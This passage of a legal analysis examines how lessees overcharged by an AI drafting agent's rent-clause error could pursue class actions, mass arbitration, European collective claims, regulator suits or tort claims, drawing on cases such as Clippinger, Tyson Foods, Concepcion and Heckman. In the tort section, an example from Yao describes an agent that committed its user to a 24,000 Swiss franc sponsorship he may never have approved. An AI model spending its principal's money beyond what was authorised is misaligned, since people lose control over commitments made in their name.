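In *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.* (2026), the Sixth Circuit considered how far a single software step can support a class action. State Farm's standard policy in Tennessee promises the "actual cash value", or market value, of a car destroyed in an accident. To estimate that value, State Farm started with reports from a company called Audatex, which used a database to find the advertised prices of similar cars. The software then reduced those prices by a "typical negotiation adjustment", on the theory that most buyers bargain.

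Jessica Clippinger lost a 2017 Dodge minivan. Audatex found four similar vans advertised at $15,800 to $18,803 and cut those prices by $790 to $940 to account for negotiation. After further adjustments for mileage and features, it valued her van at $14,490. Clippinger accepted that amount but later sued, arguing that online price comparison had largely ended haggling and that the data behind the negotiation adjustment was biased. The trial court certified a class covering about 90,000 vehicles, and a divided three-judge appeals panel agreed. On April 24, 2026, the full appeals court reversed, 10 to 7.

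The majority assumed that the accuracy of the adjustment was a common question, since an average discount is the same for everyone. But State Farm had promised only to pay what each car was worth, and the policy did not forbid any method of estimating that. If one step of the calculation was wrong, another step might have been generous enough to make up for it, and a customer who received the full value had no claim. A jury would therefore have to value each of the 90,000 cars to decide which customers were underpaid.

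Clippinger's own claim was an example of the problem. After the lawsuit began, State Farm used its right under the policy to demand an appraisal of the van. Its appraiser valued the van at $14,432, slightly less than State Farm had already paid. The other two appraisers agreed on $18,476, and State Farm paid the balance.

The trial court had planned to avoid individual valuations by rerunning each Audatex report without the adjustment and awarding the difference. The majority held that this would violate the Rules Enabling Act, which bars procedural rules from changing substantive rights. State Farm was entitled to use other evidence to show that it had paid a particular customer enough. The formula could also have hurt customers whose reports were too low for other reasons. Clippinger, for example, gained about $4,000 from the appraisal, while removing the adjustment would have added less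 than $1,000.

Judge Julia Smith Gibbons pointed out in her dissent that the class included only people whose valuations the adjustment had lowered. If the adjustment was improper, each of them received less than they should have, because they were already owed any justified increase elsewhere in the calculation. State Farm could still present evidence about individual cars when the court assessed damages. Gibbons also warned that the majority's approach could prevent a class action even if an insurer set values by throwing darts at a board, a point State Farm had conceded.

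The dissent could point to *Chadwick v. State Farm*, an Arkansas class action over the same adjustment. In 2025 a jury found that using the adjustment had breached the contract with every class member. The judge then planned about two weeks of short hearings in case the parties disputed individual amounts, and in March 2026 gave preliminary approval to a settlement. *Chadwick* shows that a court can manage such a case, but it does not refute the majority's point about the policy, which promised a result without specifying the method.

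The dissent's calculation also depends on the rest of each report being right. That seems reasonable to assume against an insurer that used the reports to pay its customers, but Clippinger's appraisals suggest that the rest of a report can be wrong by thousands of dollars. Judge John Bush argued in a concurring opinion that if each customer has to prove a car's value to a jury for a few thousand dollars at most, a class action saves little, and the cost of defending it could raise premiums.

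### The other valuation cases

The Third, Fourth, Fifth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits had already refused classes in similar cases. In November 2025, the full Fourth Circuit declined to reconsider its decision, according to Law360's *Lynn Freeman v. Progressive Direct Insurance Company*. Appeals courts elsewhere have left some certified classes in place by declining to hear early appeals, as the Eighth Circuit did in *Chadwick*, but declining an appeal does not settle the law.

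The Ninth Circuit allowed one class and refused several others, depending mainly on whether state law prohibited the challenged step.

| Case | Challenged step | Class allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hicks* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | Deducting labour costs from payments for damaged homes in Kentucky | Yes | State law prohibited the deduction |
| *Lara* (Ninth Circuit, 2022) | Unexplained deductions for a car's condition in Washington | No | The owner might still have received full value |
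| *Jama* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Deductions for condition in Washington | No | As in *Lara* |
| *Jama* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Deductions for negotiation in Washington | Yes | State regulations prohibited the deduction |
| *Ambrosio* (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | Deductions for negotiation in Arizona | No | State law did not prohibit the deduction |
| *Clippinger* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | Deductions for negotiation in Tennessee | No | State law did not prohibit the deduction |

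In *Jama*, each customer's loss was the amount of the prohibited deduction. A deduction for condition was different because it could be accurate for a badly worn car. *Ambrosio* then limited *Jama* to steps that are unlawful in themselves. Judge Michael Daly Hawkins wrote that without such a prohibition, the deduction's existence was not common evidence of liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Progressive Beats Class Action Bid in Auto Undervaluation Suit* (2025). The dissent in *Clippinger* read *Jama* more broadly, to allow a class whenever a step necessarily leaves every member underpaid.

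In *Hicks*, State Farm argued that it might have overestimated some homeowners' repair costs, which would offset the improper deduction. Under Kentucky law, the insurer could not take back any overestimate, so the court did not have to recalculate each payment. The majority in *Clippinger* found no such rule in Tennessee.

The Supreme Court refused to review *Jama* on June 16, 2025, according to Mealey's *Supreme Court Denies Auto Insurers’ Petition To Review Class Decertification Dispute* (2025). It does not appear to have taken up *Clippinger* or any of the other valuation cases. A refusal is not a ruling on who was right, so whether a class can be certified still depends on the circuit and on each state's insurance rules.

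### Applying the same test to the leases

These cases depend on whether the software's output is itself the wrong, or only one step towards a result that a court must check for each person. The leases suit a class action better than the cars in one respect, because nobody has to estimate a market value. Once a court knows that a lessee agreed to 3% a year, it can work out the overcharge from the lease text and the payment records, so all 1,200 refunds can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

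The lessees first have to prove what they agreed to, and for some of them that will take individual evidence. The 720 lessees who signed identical term sheets have the strongest case for a class, because the same evidence would prove most of each claim. Rule 23 requires only that common questions predominate, so the class could survive even if a few of these lessees renegotiated after signing.

The 360 lessees who negotiated individually will probably have to prove their agreements one at a time. Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, *Turner v. Liberty Mutual Retirement Benefit Plan*, decided in June. A former employee claimed that the company had misdescribed how years of service would count towards medical benefits. The court refused to certify a class because liability depended on phone calls and emails with particular employees.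 The lessor's emails with each of the 360 lessees would raise the same difficulty.

The 120 lessees with no record of an earlier agreement might form a separate class if they all saw the same advertisement for a 3% annual increase, or if consumer law makes the quarterly clause unfair on its face.

Suing for all 1,200 lessees as one class could therefore endanger the claims of the 720. In *Overby v. Anheuser-Busch* (2026), also in the Greenberg Traurig newsletter, the Fourth Circuit threw out a class of all the hourly employees at a brewery because their tasks and claims differed too much. It suggested that the trial court consider subclasses, which are smaller groups with more similar claims. Lawyers for the lessees could propose subclasses from the start, based on the evidence of the agreed rent. Keeping the subclasses in one lawsuit would also help meet the $5 million threshold for federal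 court.

The lessor could still argue that particular lessees knowingly paid the higher rent, or rely on releases that some had signed. Under the Rules Enabling Act, a court could not simply ignore these individual defences, but it might set them aside for later hearings if the lessor's call logs show that only a few dozen lessees had asked about their bills. The more lessees who may have known, the more the case resembles *Clippinger*.

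An error that varies between agreements also makes it harder to say who belongs to the class. The Greenberg Traurig newsletter reports that the Tenth Circuit accepts any class defined by clear, objective criteria, even if finding the members requires a large search of the records. The Third Circuit also requires a practical way to find them. A class defined as "everyone who signed the standard term sheet and paid increases more than once a year" should satisfy both courts, because the lessor has the term sheets and the bills.

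Filing a class action normally pauses the limitation period for every proposed member, under the Supreme Court's *American Pipe* decision for federal claims and under similar rules in many states. In *Grace v. RTX Corporation* (2026), the Fourth Circuit held that the period resumes when the trial court denies certification, even if the plaintiffs appeal. A lessee who waits for the outcome of the appeal may be too late to sue alone.

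Class actions are of little use to the lessor in correcting the 300 leases that omit the increase. Rule 23 permits a lawsuit against a class of defendants, but courts rarely certify such a class. No lessee would have much reason to defend 299 others over $1,090.80, and each may have a different account of what it agreed to.

### When a sample can prove the claims

*Dukes* and *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) set the main limits on statistical proof in class actions. In *Dukes*, a lower court had approved a plan to examine a sample of the women's claims, work out the share that were valid, and apply that share and the average award to the rest of the class. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend its decision about each woman.

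In *Tyson*, the Supreme Court allowed a class to use an average. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted overtime pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, and the company had kept no adequate record of it. An expert estimated the average time from 744 video observations. The Court held that the class could use the estimate because each worker could have relied on it in an individual lawsuit.

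Under that test, the lessor's sample of 300 leases would not prove that any particular lessee overpaid, because a lessee suing alone would have to produce the lease and the bills, both of which exist. The sample could still help show that the class is large enough, or that the error came from the system rather than scattered typing mistakes.

Statistical evidence would be more useful if the agent's logs were missing. Suppose the vendor deleted the raw output for every lease but kept the instructions, and 30 replays of the same request all produce the quarterly clause. A single lessee could use that result as evidence that the agent caused the error, so under *Tyson* a class should be able to use it too. The lessor would still have to be allowed to show that an employee had typed the clause into a particular lease.

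After *Clippinger*, defendants are likely to challenge such methods more often. HSF Kramer (2026) reads the decision as suggesting that new forms of mathematical proof may violate the Rules Enabling Act if they obscure differences between class members, and expects it to help defendants in discrimination and toxic exposure cases. But the problem in *Clippinger* was that the formula excluded all other evidence of a car's value, which a replay that the lessor can contradict does not do.

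Some AI errors can be detected across a group but not proved for any one person. Suppose an AI agent sets a higher rent for 1,000 sole traders than for other customers, and tests show that a fair agent would have done so for only 800 of them. About 200 were overcharged, but if the agent's output varies from run to run, nobody can identify them. A court could require the lessor to pay the total loss of 200 people, divided among all 1,000, so that each receives a fifth of a full award. Courts have been reluctant to adopt such proportional recovery without legislation, because it underpays those who were harmed and pays others who were not.

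### Class members without a concrete injury

A federal court can award damages only to people with standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had placed alerts on the files of 8,185 people because their names resembled those on a government list that included terrorists and drug traffickers. The bureau had sent reports on 1,853 of these people to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that this group had standing to claim damages for the bureau's careless matching. The other 6,332 people lacked standing for that claim because the misleading alerts had stayed in the bureau's files.

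An overcharged lessee clearly has a concrete injury. But the faulty clause causes no financial loss until month four, and it never causes any if the lessor bills the correct rate from its deal records. In a claim for damages, an unused clause resembles an alert that never left the bureau's files. A lessee who has not been overcharged might still want a court to correct the lease before the next bill.

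*TransUnion* did not decide whether a judge may certify a class that includes some uninjured people. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis* but dismissed the case on June 5, 2025 without answering it. Justice Kavanaugh dissented and would have held that common questions do not predominate in a damages class that mixes injured and uninjured members. In March 2026, the court declined to hear another case on the issue, *Painters and Allied Trades District Council 82 Health Care Fund v. Takeda*, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

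Kroger has now asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide the question. Its Fred Meyer stores in Oregon charged 10-cent bottle deposits on exempt orange juice containers, and the customers want $200 each in statutory damages. The stores had refunded more than a thousand of the deposits before the lawsuit. By Kroger's count, refunds in 2018 came to 11.6% of the deposits it had collected on those containers, but the Ninth Circuit still allowed the class. After the customers chose not to file a response, the Supreme Court requested one, due on December 4, according to the docket for *The Kroger Co. v. Elisha Solano* (2026).

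The Kroger petition, which is one party's argument, divides the appeals courts into three groups: those that reject a class with any uninjured members, those that tolerate a very small number, and those that allow many. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Whether Federal Courts May Certify Class Actions* also reports differing approaches, with several appeals courts treating uninjured members as a factor under Rule 23 rather than a constitutional bar. Even the Ninth Circuit, among the more permissive, requires unnamed members seeking damages to show standing once the certified case reaches summary judgment, where a judge can decide claims without a trial (Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Spring 2026* (2026)).

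The lessees' lawyers can avoid most of this dispute by defining the class as everyone who paid more than the agreed rent and has not received a full refund. If the lessor refunded 140 lessees before the lawsuit, a class of everyone whose lease contains the quarterly clause would also include them, and nearly 12% of its members would have no remaining loss. In a 2019 antitrust case about rail freight, the D.C. Circuit found that 12.7% was too many.

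### The age-discrimination case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a prominent example of a very large group bringing claims over one AI system, but it uses a different procedure from a class action. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, and alleges that its AI screening tools discriminate by race, disability and age. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software.

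In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for the age claims. It covers applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's system had declined to recommend since September 2020. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied for different jobs at different employers. Lin held that those differences did not outweigh the shared question of whether the system disadvantaged older applicants. In July 2025 she extended the collective to people screened with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday acquired.

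This decision is weaker support for a class of lessees than it may appear. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act uses the collective procedure from federal wage law, which requires members to be "similarly situated". Courts in California have applied that test leniently at the preliminary stage, where the main consequence is that other applicants receive notice. Workday can ask the judge to break up the collective after the parties have exchanged evidence. Under Rule 23, the lessees would have to prove predominance before the class is certified.

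| | Collective action for age discrimination | Rule 23(b)(3) class action |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People who file written consent | Everyone in the class who does not opt out |
| Main test | Members are similarly situated | Common questions predominate |
| Who is bound by the result | Those who joined | Everyone who stayed in |
| Limitation period | Generally runs for each person until that person joins | Normally pauses for everyone when the case is filed |

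The lessees could not bring a collective action, because Congress has provided for it only under particular employment statutes. It would also suit them poorly, because they would have to opt in and most have not noticed the overcharge. If only 10% of them returned a consent form, a claim worth $6.58 million would shrink to about $658,000.

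## Claims where a class action is barred or unavailable

Even the 720 lessees with identical term sheets cannot bring a class action if their leases require individual arbitration. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker, whose rulings courts rarely overturn. A class waiver limits each lessee to an individual claim. Businesses often include both in their standard terms, so the leases with the faulty rent clause may well contain them.

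### Class waivers after Concepcion

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any other contract. California's courts used one such ground, unconscionability, to strike out class waivers in take-it-or-leave-it consumer contracts when a company had allegedly cheated many people out of small sums. Vincent and Liza Concepcion relied on that rule after AT&T offered them a free phone and charged them sales tax on it. The tax was about $30.22, according to Simpson Thacher's *Supreme Court Finds the Discover Bank Rule Preempted by FAA* (2011).

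In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Act overrides California's rule. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that class procedures make arbitration slower, costlier and more formal, which defeats its purpose. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Court enforced a class waiver against a restaurant that could win at most $38,549 and would have needed to spend several hundred thousand dollars on expert evidence. A lessee therefore cannot avoid a class waiver by showing that hiring an expert to analyze the drafting agent's logs would cost more than the overcharge.

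The error in the rent clause does not release the lessee from arbitration. Courts treat an arbitration clause as a separate agreement, so the arbitrator decides any argument that the whole lease rests on a mistake.

The drafting agent may also have written the dispute terms inconsistently, so lawyers on both sides should check them in every lease. If the agent omitted both the arbitration clause and the class waiver, the lessee can join a class action. If it omitted only the waiver, the lessee gains little, because under *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019) courts cannot order class arbitration unless the parties clearly agreed to it. If it omitted only the arbitration clause, the Federal Arbitration Act does not protect the waiver, and state law determines whether the waiver is valid.

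### Mass arbitration and its fees

Some lawyers now file thousands of individual arbitration demands at once. In consumer cases the company pays most of the provider's fees, so it can owe millions before anyone decides whether the claims are valid. In *Jones v. Starz Entertainment, LLC* (2025), one law firm submitted 100,978 identical privacy demands against the streaming service Starz and later pursued 7,300 of them. The provider, JAMS, charged $2,000 per filing and capped the consumer's share at $250. Starz would have owed the remaining $1,750 per filing, or $12,775,000 in total, to start the 7,300 cases.

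The other leading US provider, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), charges in stages. Its *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) applies to 25 or more similar demands from claimants whose lawyers are coordinating. Suppose all 1,200 overcharged lessees are consumers and take their claims to a hearing.

| Stage | Lessor pays | Lessees pay together |
|---|---|---|
| Filing (counts towards the case fees) | $8,125 | $3,125 |
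| Case fees | 500 × $325 + 700 × $250 = $337,500 | 500 × $125 + 700 × $75 = $115,000 |
| Direct appointment of arbitrators | 1,200 × $450 = $540,000 | 1,200 × $50 = $60,000 |
| Final fees | 1,200 × $600 = $720,000 | None |
| Total | $1,597,500 | $175,000 |

The lessor also pays the arbitrators $300 an hour. Five hours per case would add $1.8 million and bring its total bill to $3,397,500, or about $2,831 per lease. The total is about half of the three-year overcharge of $6,582,348. If the leases were only a year old and the lessees wanted only their money back, the same bill would be about five times the $661,056 in dispute.

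The lessor owes these fees even if it wins, unless the arbitrator finds a claim frivolous or abusive. With the full three-year overcharge at stake, fighting every case would cost less than conceding only if the lessor expected to win more than about 52% of them ($3,397,500 ÷ $6,582,348), not counting its own lawyers' fees. However, the lessor owes only $8,125 when the lessees file, and it can settle before the later stages.

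At JAMS, the initial filing fees depend on whether the arbitration clause adopts its mass procedures. These have a flat filing fee of $7,500, of which the business pays at least $5,000, according to Skadden's *JAMS Adopts Mass Arbitration Procedures and Guidelines* (2024). There are further fees for administrators and arbitrators. But JAMS's *Mass Arbitration Procedures* apply only if the parties have agreed to them in writing. If the drafting agent also left that agreement out of the arbitration clause, filing fees at the rate in the Starz case would cost the lessor 1,200 × $1,750 = $2.1 million.

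Some companies refuse to pay arbitration fees. In *Frazier v. X Corp* (2d Cir. 2025), former Twitter employees filed thousands of arbitration demands, and Twitter stopped paying more than half of the fees. JAMS, the arbitration provider, would not appoint arbitrators until the fees were paid. A trial judge ordered Twitter to pay, but the appeals court reversed because the arbitrator or the provider must resolve fee disputes in an ongoing arbitration. One employee, Yunfeng Zhang, advanced $5,000 and won a ruling that Twitter owed nearly all the fees. Twitter then disputed whether that ruling applied to anyone else.

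Lessees in that position could advance the fees themselves, or ask the provider to close the cases and then try to sue in court. California law helps them more, because a company that deliberately misses the state's 30-day deadline for paying arbitration fees can lose its right to arbitrate.

### Batching rules and Heckman v. Live Nation

Companies have tried to contain these costs with batching rules, which group similar demands or decide a few test cases first. Ticketmaster adopted an aggressive version in 2021, when it moved its customers' disputes, including those over past purchases, to a new arbitration company called New Era ADR. New Era's rules called for grouping similar claims, deciding three test cases and applying the results to the rest. The Ninth Circuit rejected this arrangement in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024).

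The other customers received no notice of the test cases, could not take part in them and could not leave the batch beforehand. The rules gave customers no right to obtain evidence from the company and limited closing arguments to about five pages. The Ninth Circuit found the arbitration agreement unconscionable under California law.

The court gave a second reason, which could affect more companies. It held that the Federal Arbitration Act protects traditional arbitration between two parties, and that New Era's scheme was not arbitration of that kind. *Concepcion* therefore did not apply, and California's old rule against class waivers did. Judge Lawrence VanDyke would have decided the case on this ground alone. A lessor whose arbitration process resembles a class action but lacks its protections could therefore face a class action in court.

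Later decisions have depended on how batching treats the people who are waiting. In *Jones*, the Ninth Circuit left in place JAMS's decision to put all 7,300 claims before one arbitrator, because each customer was still bringing an individual claim. The judges also suspected that the claimants' lawyers wanted to run up costs until Starz settled. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Managing Mass Arbitration Risk* (2026) reports that a California federal court rejected a similar challenge in *Carolus v. Coinbase*. In *Kohler v. Whaleco*, another court enforced a batching clause that did not use test cases, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Update on Heckman v. Live Nation*.

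Delay can still invalidate a clause. In *Pandolfi v. Aviagames, Inc* (2025), which is not binding precedent, the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce a gaming company's batching rule because long waits could deter players from bringing claims at all. If a lease allowed 50 of the 1,200 claims to proceed at a time and each batch took six months, the last lessees would wait 12 years for a result.

The Supreme Court declined to review either *Heckman* or *Pandolfi*, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Amici Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The business group filed it to support H&R Block, a tax preparer appealing a ruling that refused to enforce its arbitration agreement. By the Chamber's account, H&R Block's rules let claimants choose half of the test cases, pause the limitation period for those who wait, and do not bind those claimants to the results. These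 features answer several of the objections in *Heckman*. A lessor that wants a batching clause would be wise to include them, although the trial judge still found H&R Block's version unfair.

### Options for small businesses in the United States

Many equipment lessees are businesses, and for them the fee burden is reversed. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule for Non-Consumer and Non-Employment/Workplace Disputes* (2026), which applies to 100 or more demands, the claimants pay the fees. For 1,200 lessees, case fees would be 500 × $925 + 700 × $775 = $1,005,000. Final fees of $800 each would add $960,000, for a total of $1,965,000, or $1,637.50 per lessee, excluding the arbitrators' pay.

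That figure applies only if the lessees ask just for money. Most of them need the arbitrator to correct the lease before they can claim a refund, and the final fee is at least $2,200 when a party seeks anything besides money. Each lessee's share would then be $3,037.50, more than half of a three-year claim. The arbitrator can order the lessor to reimburse these fees, but the lessees have to pay them first, so mass filing puts little pressure on the lessor.

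Small-claims court may be cheaper, and some arbitration clauses allow it. In California, a company can claim up to $6,250 there, enough for the full overcharge of $5,485.29. The judge can also reform the contract. The owner normally has to present the case without a lawyer, which is realistic for a lessee with a signed term sheet but less so for one whose case depends on the agent's logs.

If the lease contains no arbitration clause or class waiver, a small business can join a class action like anyone else. Where no class is possible, one lessee's victory in court may still help others, because US courts can stop a defendant from reopening an issue it has fully litigated and lost, such as whether its agent changed "year" to "quarter".

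### Collective claims in the EU and England

Arbitration clauses are less of an obstacle for European consumers. EU law's list of potentially unfair terms includes clauses that force consumers into arbitration outside the ordinary legal framework. In England, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer whose claim is £5,000 or less.

Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828), "qualified entities" sue on behalf of consumers, instead of one consumer suing for the class. Each member state designates these entities, which are mainly consumer organisations and public bodies. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be a non-profit, be independent of outside commercial interests, and have worked publicly in consumer protection for at least 12 months.

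A qualified entity can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the business was at fault. It can also seek redress, such as compensation, a lower price or the end of a contract. Each country decides whether its residents must opt in to a claim for redress or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live elsewhere must always opt in.

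The directive covers only breaches of the EU laws listed in its annex, which include the rules on unfair terms and misleading commercial practices, and now the AI Act. A consumer group could argue that the quarterly clause is unfair, or that the lessor misled people by advertising an annual increase. Failing to record what one lessee had agreed by phone would not be enough on its own.

The directive does not cover business lessees, but national laws can be wider. Germany treats businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets as consumers in its redress actions. The Dutch collective action law is not limited to consumers.

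England has no general opt-out class action, only a procedure for competition claims in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Claimants have to join group litigation individually. An older rule lets one person represent everyone with "the same interest" in a claim. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, tried to use it on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked the claim because each user would have had to prove some damage or distress.

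The judgment is less discouraging for overcharged lessees. Lord Leggatt explained that a representative can claim damages if the court can calculate them on a basis common to everyone represented, and gave the example of a fixed fee that a business wrongly charged every customer. The rent error follows one formula, so lessees with identical term sheets would have a good argument for claiming damages this way. For lessees whose term sheets differ, a representative could ask the court to decide only the shared issues and leave individual claims for later. This helps little when each claim is small, because someone still has to pay for the individual stage.

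Businesses can use the representative rule too. In *Commission Recovery v Marks & Clerk* (2024), the Court of Appeal let a claim over alleged secret commissions proceed on behalf of a patent firm's clients.

### Suits by regulators and attorneys general

A public authority can sometimes recover money for lessees who cannot sue together. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency could seek damages for an employee who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency itself had not agreed to arbitrate. A California appeals court applied the same reasoning in 2023 to state suits against Uber and Lyft.

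State attorneys general can generally use consumer protection laws to seek court orders, refunds for customers, and civil penalties, which go to the government. New York's penalty for deceptive practices is up to $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each of the 1,200 leases as a violation, the lessor could owe up to $6 million on top of any refunds.

Some of these powers also protect businesses. New York's Executive Law section 63(12) covers repeated fraud or illegality against any customer. In 2020 the state's attorney general used it to win a case against Northern Leasing Systems, which leased credit-card terminals to small businesses. The case concerned deceptive sales and collection practices, which are easier to challenge under that law than an honest drafting error.

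Refunds have been harder for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to obtain since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ended the agency's practice of seeking them directly in court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. Section 19 still allows courts to order refunds and reform contracts, for businesses as well as consumers. Unless the company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency must first obtain an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue a lessor that corrected the error promptly, but it might pursue one that confirmed the error pattern and kept billing.

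Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself whether a business broke consumer law. It can order redress and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. EU countries have their own authorities, and Hungary's brought the *Invitel* case on unfair price changes. Lessees do not control these agencies, which may decide that a $6.58 million overcharge is too small to pursue.

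The table matches the main routes to the lessee's position.

| Counterparty | Dispute clause | Jurisdiction | Available route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer or small business | No arbitration clause or class waiver | United States | Class action, if the claims meet Rule 23; otherwise small-claims court |
| Consumer or small business | Class waiver without arbitration | United States | Class action if state law makes the waiver invalid |
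| Consumer | Individual arbitration with a class waiver | United States | Mass arbitration, small-claims court if the clause allows it, or a suit by the attorney general |
| Consumer | Arbitration with unfair batching rules | California | Ask a court to strike out the arbitration agreement, then seek a class action |
| Small business | Individual arbitration with a class waiver | United States | Individual arbitration, small-claims court if the clause allows it, or the attorney general in some states |
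| Consumer | None, or an unfair arbitration clause | EU | Representative action by a qualified entity, or a national authority |
| Small business | No arbitration clause | EU | National collective action where available, as in the Netherlands and, for very small businesses, Germany |
| Consumer | None, or an unfair arbitration clause | England | Representative claim if the loss follows a common formula, opt-in group litigation, or the Competition and Markets Authority |
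| Small business | No arbitration clause | England | Representative claim on the same condition, or opt-in group litigation |
| Small business | Arbitration clause | EU or England | Usually individual arbitration |

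## Using tort law and mass tort proceedings

A lessee can bring contract claims only against the lessor. That is a problem if the lessor is insolvent or if an arbitration clause makes the claim too expensive. The vendor and the developer may have more money, but the lessee has no contract with either and would have to sue them in tort, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The lessor may also want to sue in tort, because its contract with the vendor usually caps the vendor's liability and it often has no contract with the developer.

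### The economic loss rule

To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and caused them a kind of harm that the law compensates. The economic loss rule usually defeats the claim when the only harm is financial, as it is for an overcharged lessee, with no injury to a person or damage to other property. The rule also applies to product liability claims.

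In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on supertankers damaged only themselves, and the ships' charterers sought repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court rejected their product liability claim because a commercial buyer can negotiate a warranty instead. That reasoning applies to the lessor, which could bargain with its vendor, but poorly to the lessee, which may not even know that a vendor exists.

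Financial losses can spread without any obvious limit, which gives courts another reason to reject claims by people who have no contract with the defendant. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost customers. The California Supreme Court rejected those claims in 2019. An error in a widely used AI model could likewise affect lessees, the banks that bought their leases and the businesses that depend on both.

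States differ on how far the rule extends. Florida has applied it only in product liability cases since 2013, but a lessee there would still have to show that the vendor owed it a duty.

The lessor's own loss is also smaller than it looks, because refunding the overcharge returns money it should never have received. Its losses are the cost of investigating and settling the claims, plus any rent it cannot recover on the 300 leases with no increase.

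### Misstatement, professional duty and fraud

Negligent misstatement is the oldest exception. Under section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a business that carelessly supplies false information can owe damages for financial loss, but only to the limited group it meant to guide. In the New York case *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), public weighers who certified the wrong weight for a shipment of beans had to compensate the buyer, because they knew the buyer would pay according to their certificate. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the same court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on their audit, because anyone might have relied on it.

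The exception could help a lessor whose vendor carelessly claimed to have tested the agent on rent clauses, though some courts would still confine the lessor to its contract. It would rarely help a lessee, because the lessee never saw the vendor's claims and a rent clause creates an obligation rather than stating a fact. A cover note that read "your rent rises by 3% a year" would be a false statement of fact, but a court would probably attribute it to the lessor.

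Professionals sometimes owe a duty to people who are not their clients. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a California notary prepared a will without having it properly witnessed, and the intended beneficiary recovered the lost inheritance. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *White v Jones* (1995), after solicitors delayed drawing up a new will. In both cases, the document was supposed to benefit the person who sued. A lessee, by contrast, is on the other side of the deal, so a lawyer who approves the lessor's template normally owes a duty only to the lessor. A drafting agent is also not a professional, and US courts have mostly declined to recognise "computer malpractice" since a federal court in New Jersey rejected it in 1979.

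That may change as AI systems do more of a professional's work. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts divide responsibility according to how a person and an AI agent worked together. When a person carries out an AI's recommendations, Yao would borrow from professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. When the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, the closer comparison is to an independent contractor. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. According to Yao, the interaction log should show whether Heyneman had accepted that route or never had the chance to reject it. A lessor's instructions and logs could show the same about the quarterly clause. This would help identify who was at fault, but a lessee would still have to overcome the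 economic loss rule.

Fraud is a stronger exception, because the rule generally does not protect a party that lied to win a contract. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the California Supreme Court also allowed claims for deliberate concealment during a contract, if the duty to disclose exists independently of the contract and the harm goes beyond the risks the parties had in mind. If the vendor's support records show that the agent writes "quarter" for "year", and a salesperson tells the lessor that rent clauses have no known faults, the lessor would have a good claim. A developer's general knowledge that its model makes mistakes would not be enough to support a claim.

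### When the loss becomes physical or personal

The economic loss rule does not bar claims for physical injury. In a variation on the lease example, suppose the equipment is forklifts and the agent leaves out the lessor's duty to inspect the brakes. Nobody inspects them, and a worker is hurt. The worker can sue in negligence and recover medical bills and lost wages, because those financial losses result from an injury. The lessor is the most obvious defendant. To hold the vendor liable, the worker would have to show that the missing clause caused the missed inspection and that the vendor should have foreseen such an accident.

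Cancelled health cover can cause financial loss, such as an unpaid hospital bill, or physical injury, if a patient goes without treatment and becomes sicker. But in the United States, federal law displaces many claims for these harms. Under *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), people with most employer health plans cannot use state tort law to sue over a refusal to cover treatment. Medicare patients met a similar obstacle when they sued UnitedHealth, accusing it of using a faulty algorithm to cut short their nursing care. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let them sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith.

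A tenant evicted because of a drafting error can sue the landlord for wrongful eviction. The tenant's negligence claim against the software vendor is weaker. Moving costs and higher rent are financial losses, which are harder to recover in negligence, and many states do not award damages for distress in an ordinary negligence case unless the distress leads to physical harm.

### The UK Legal Statement on AI harms

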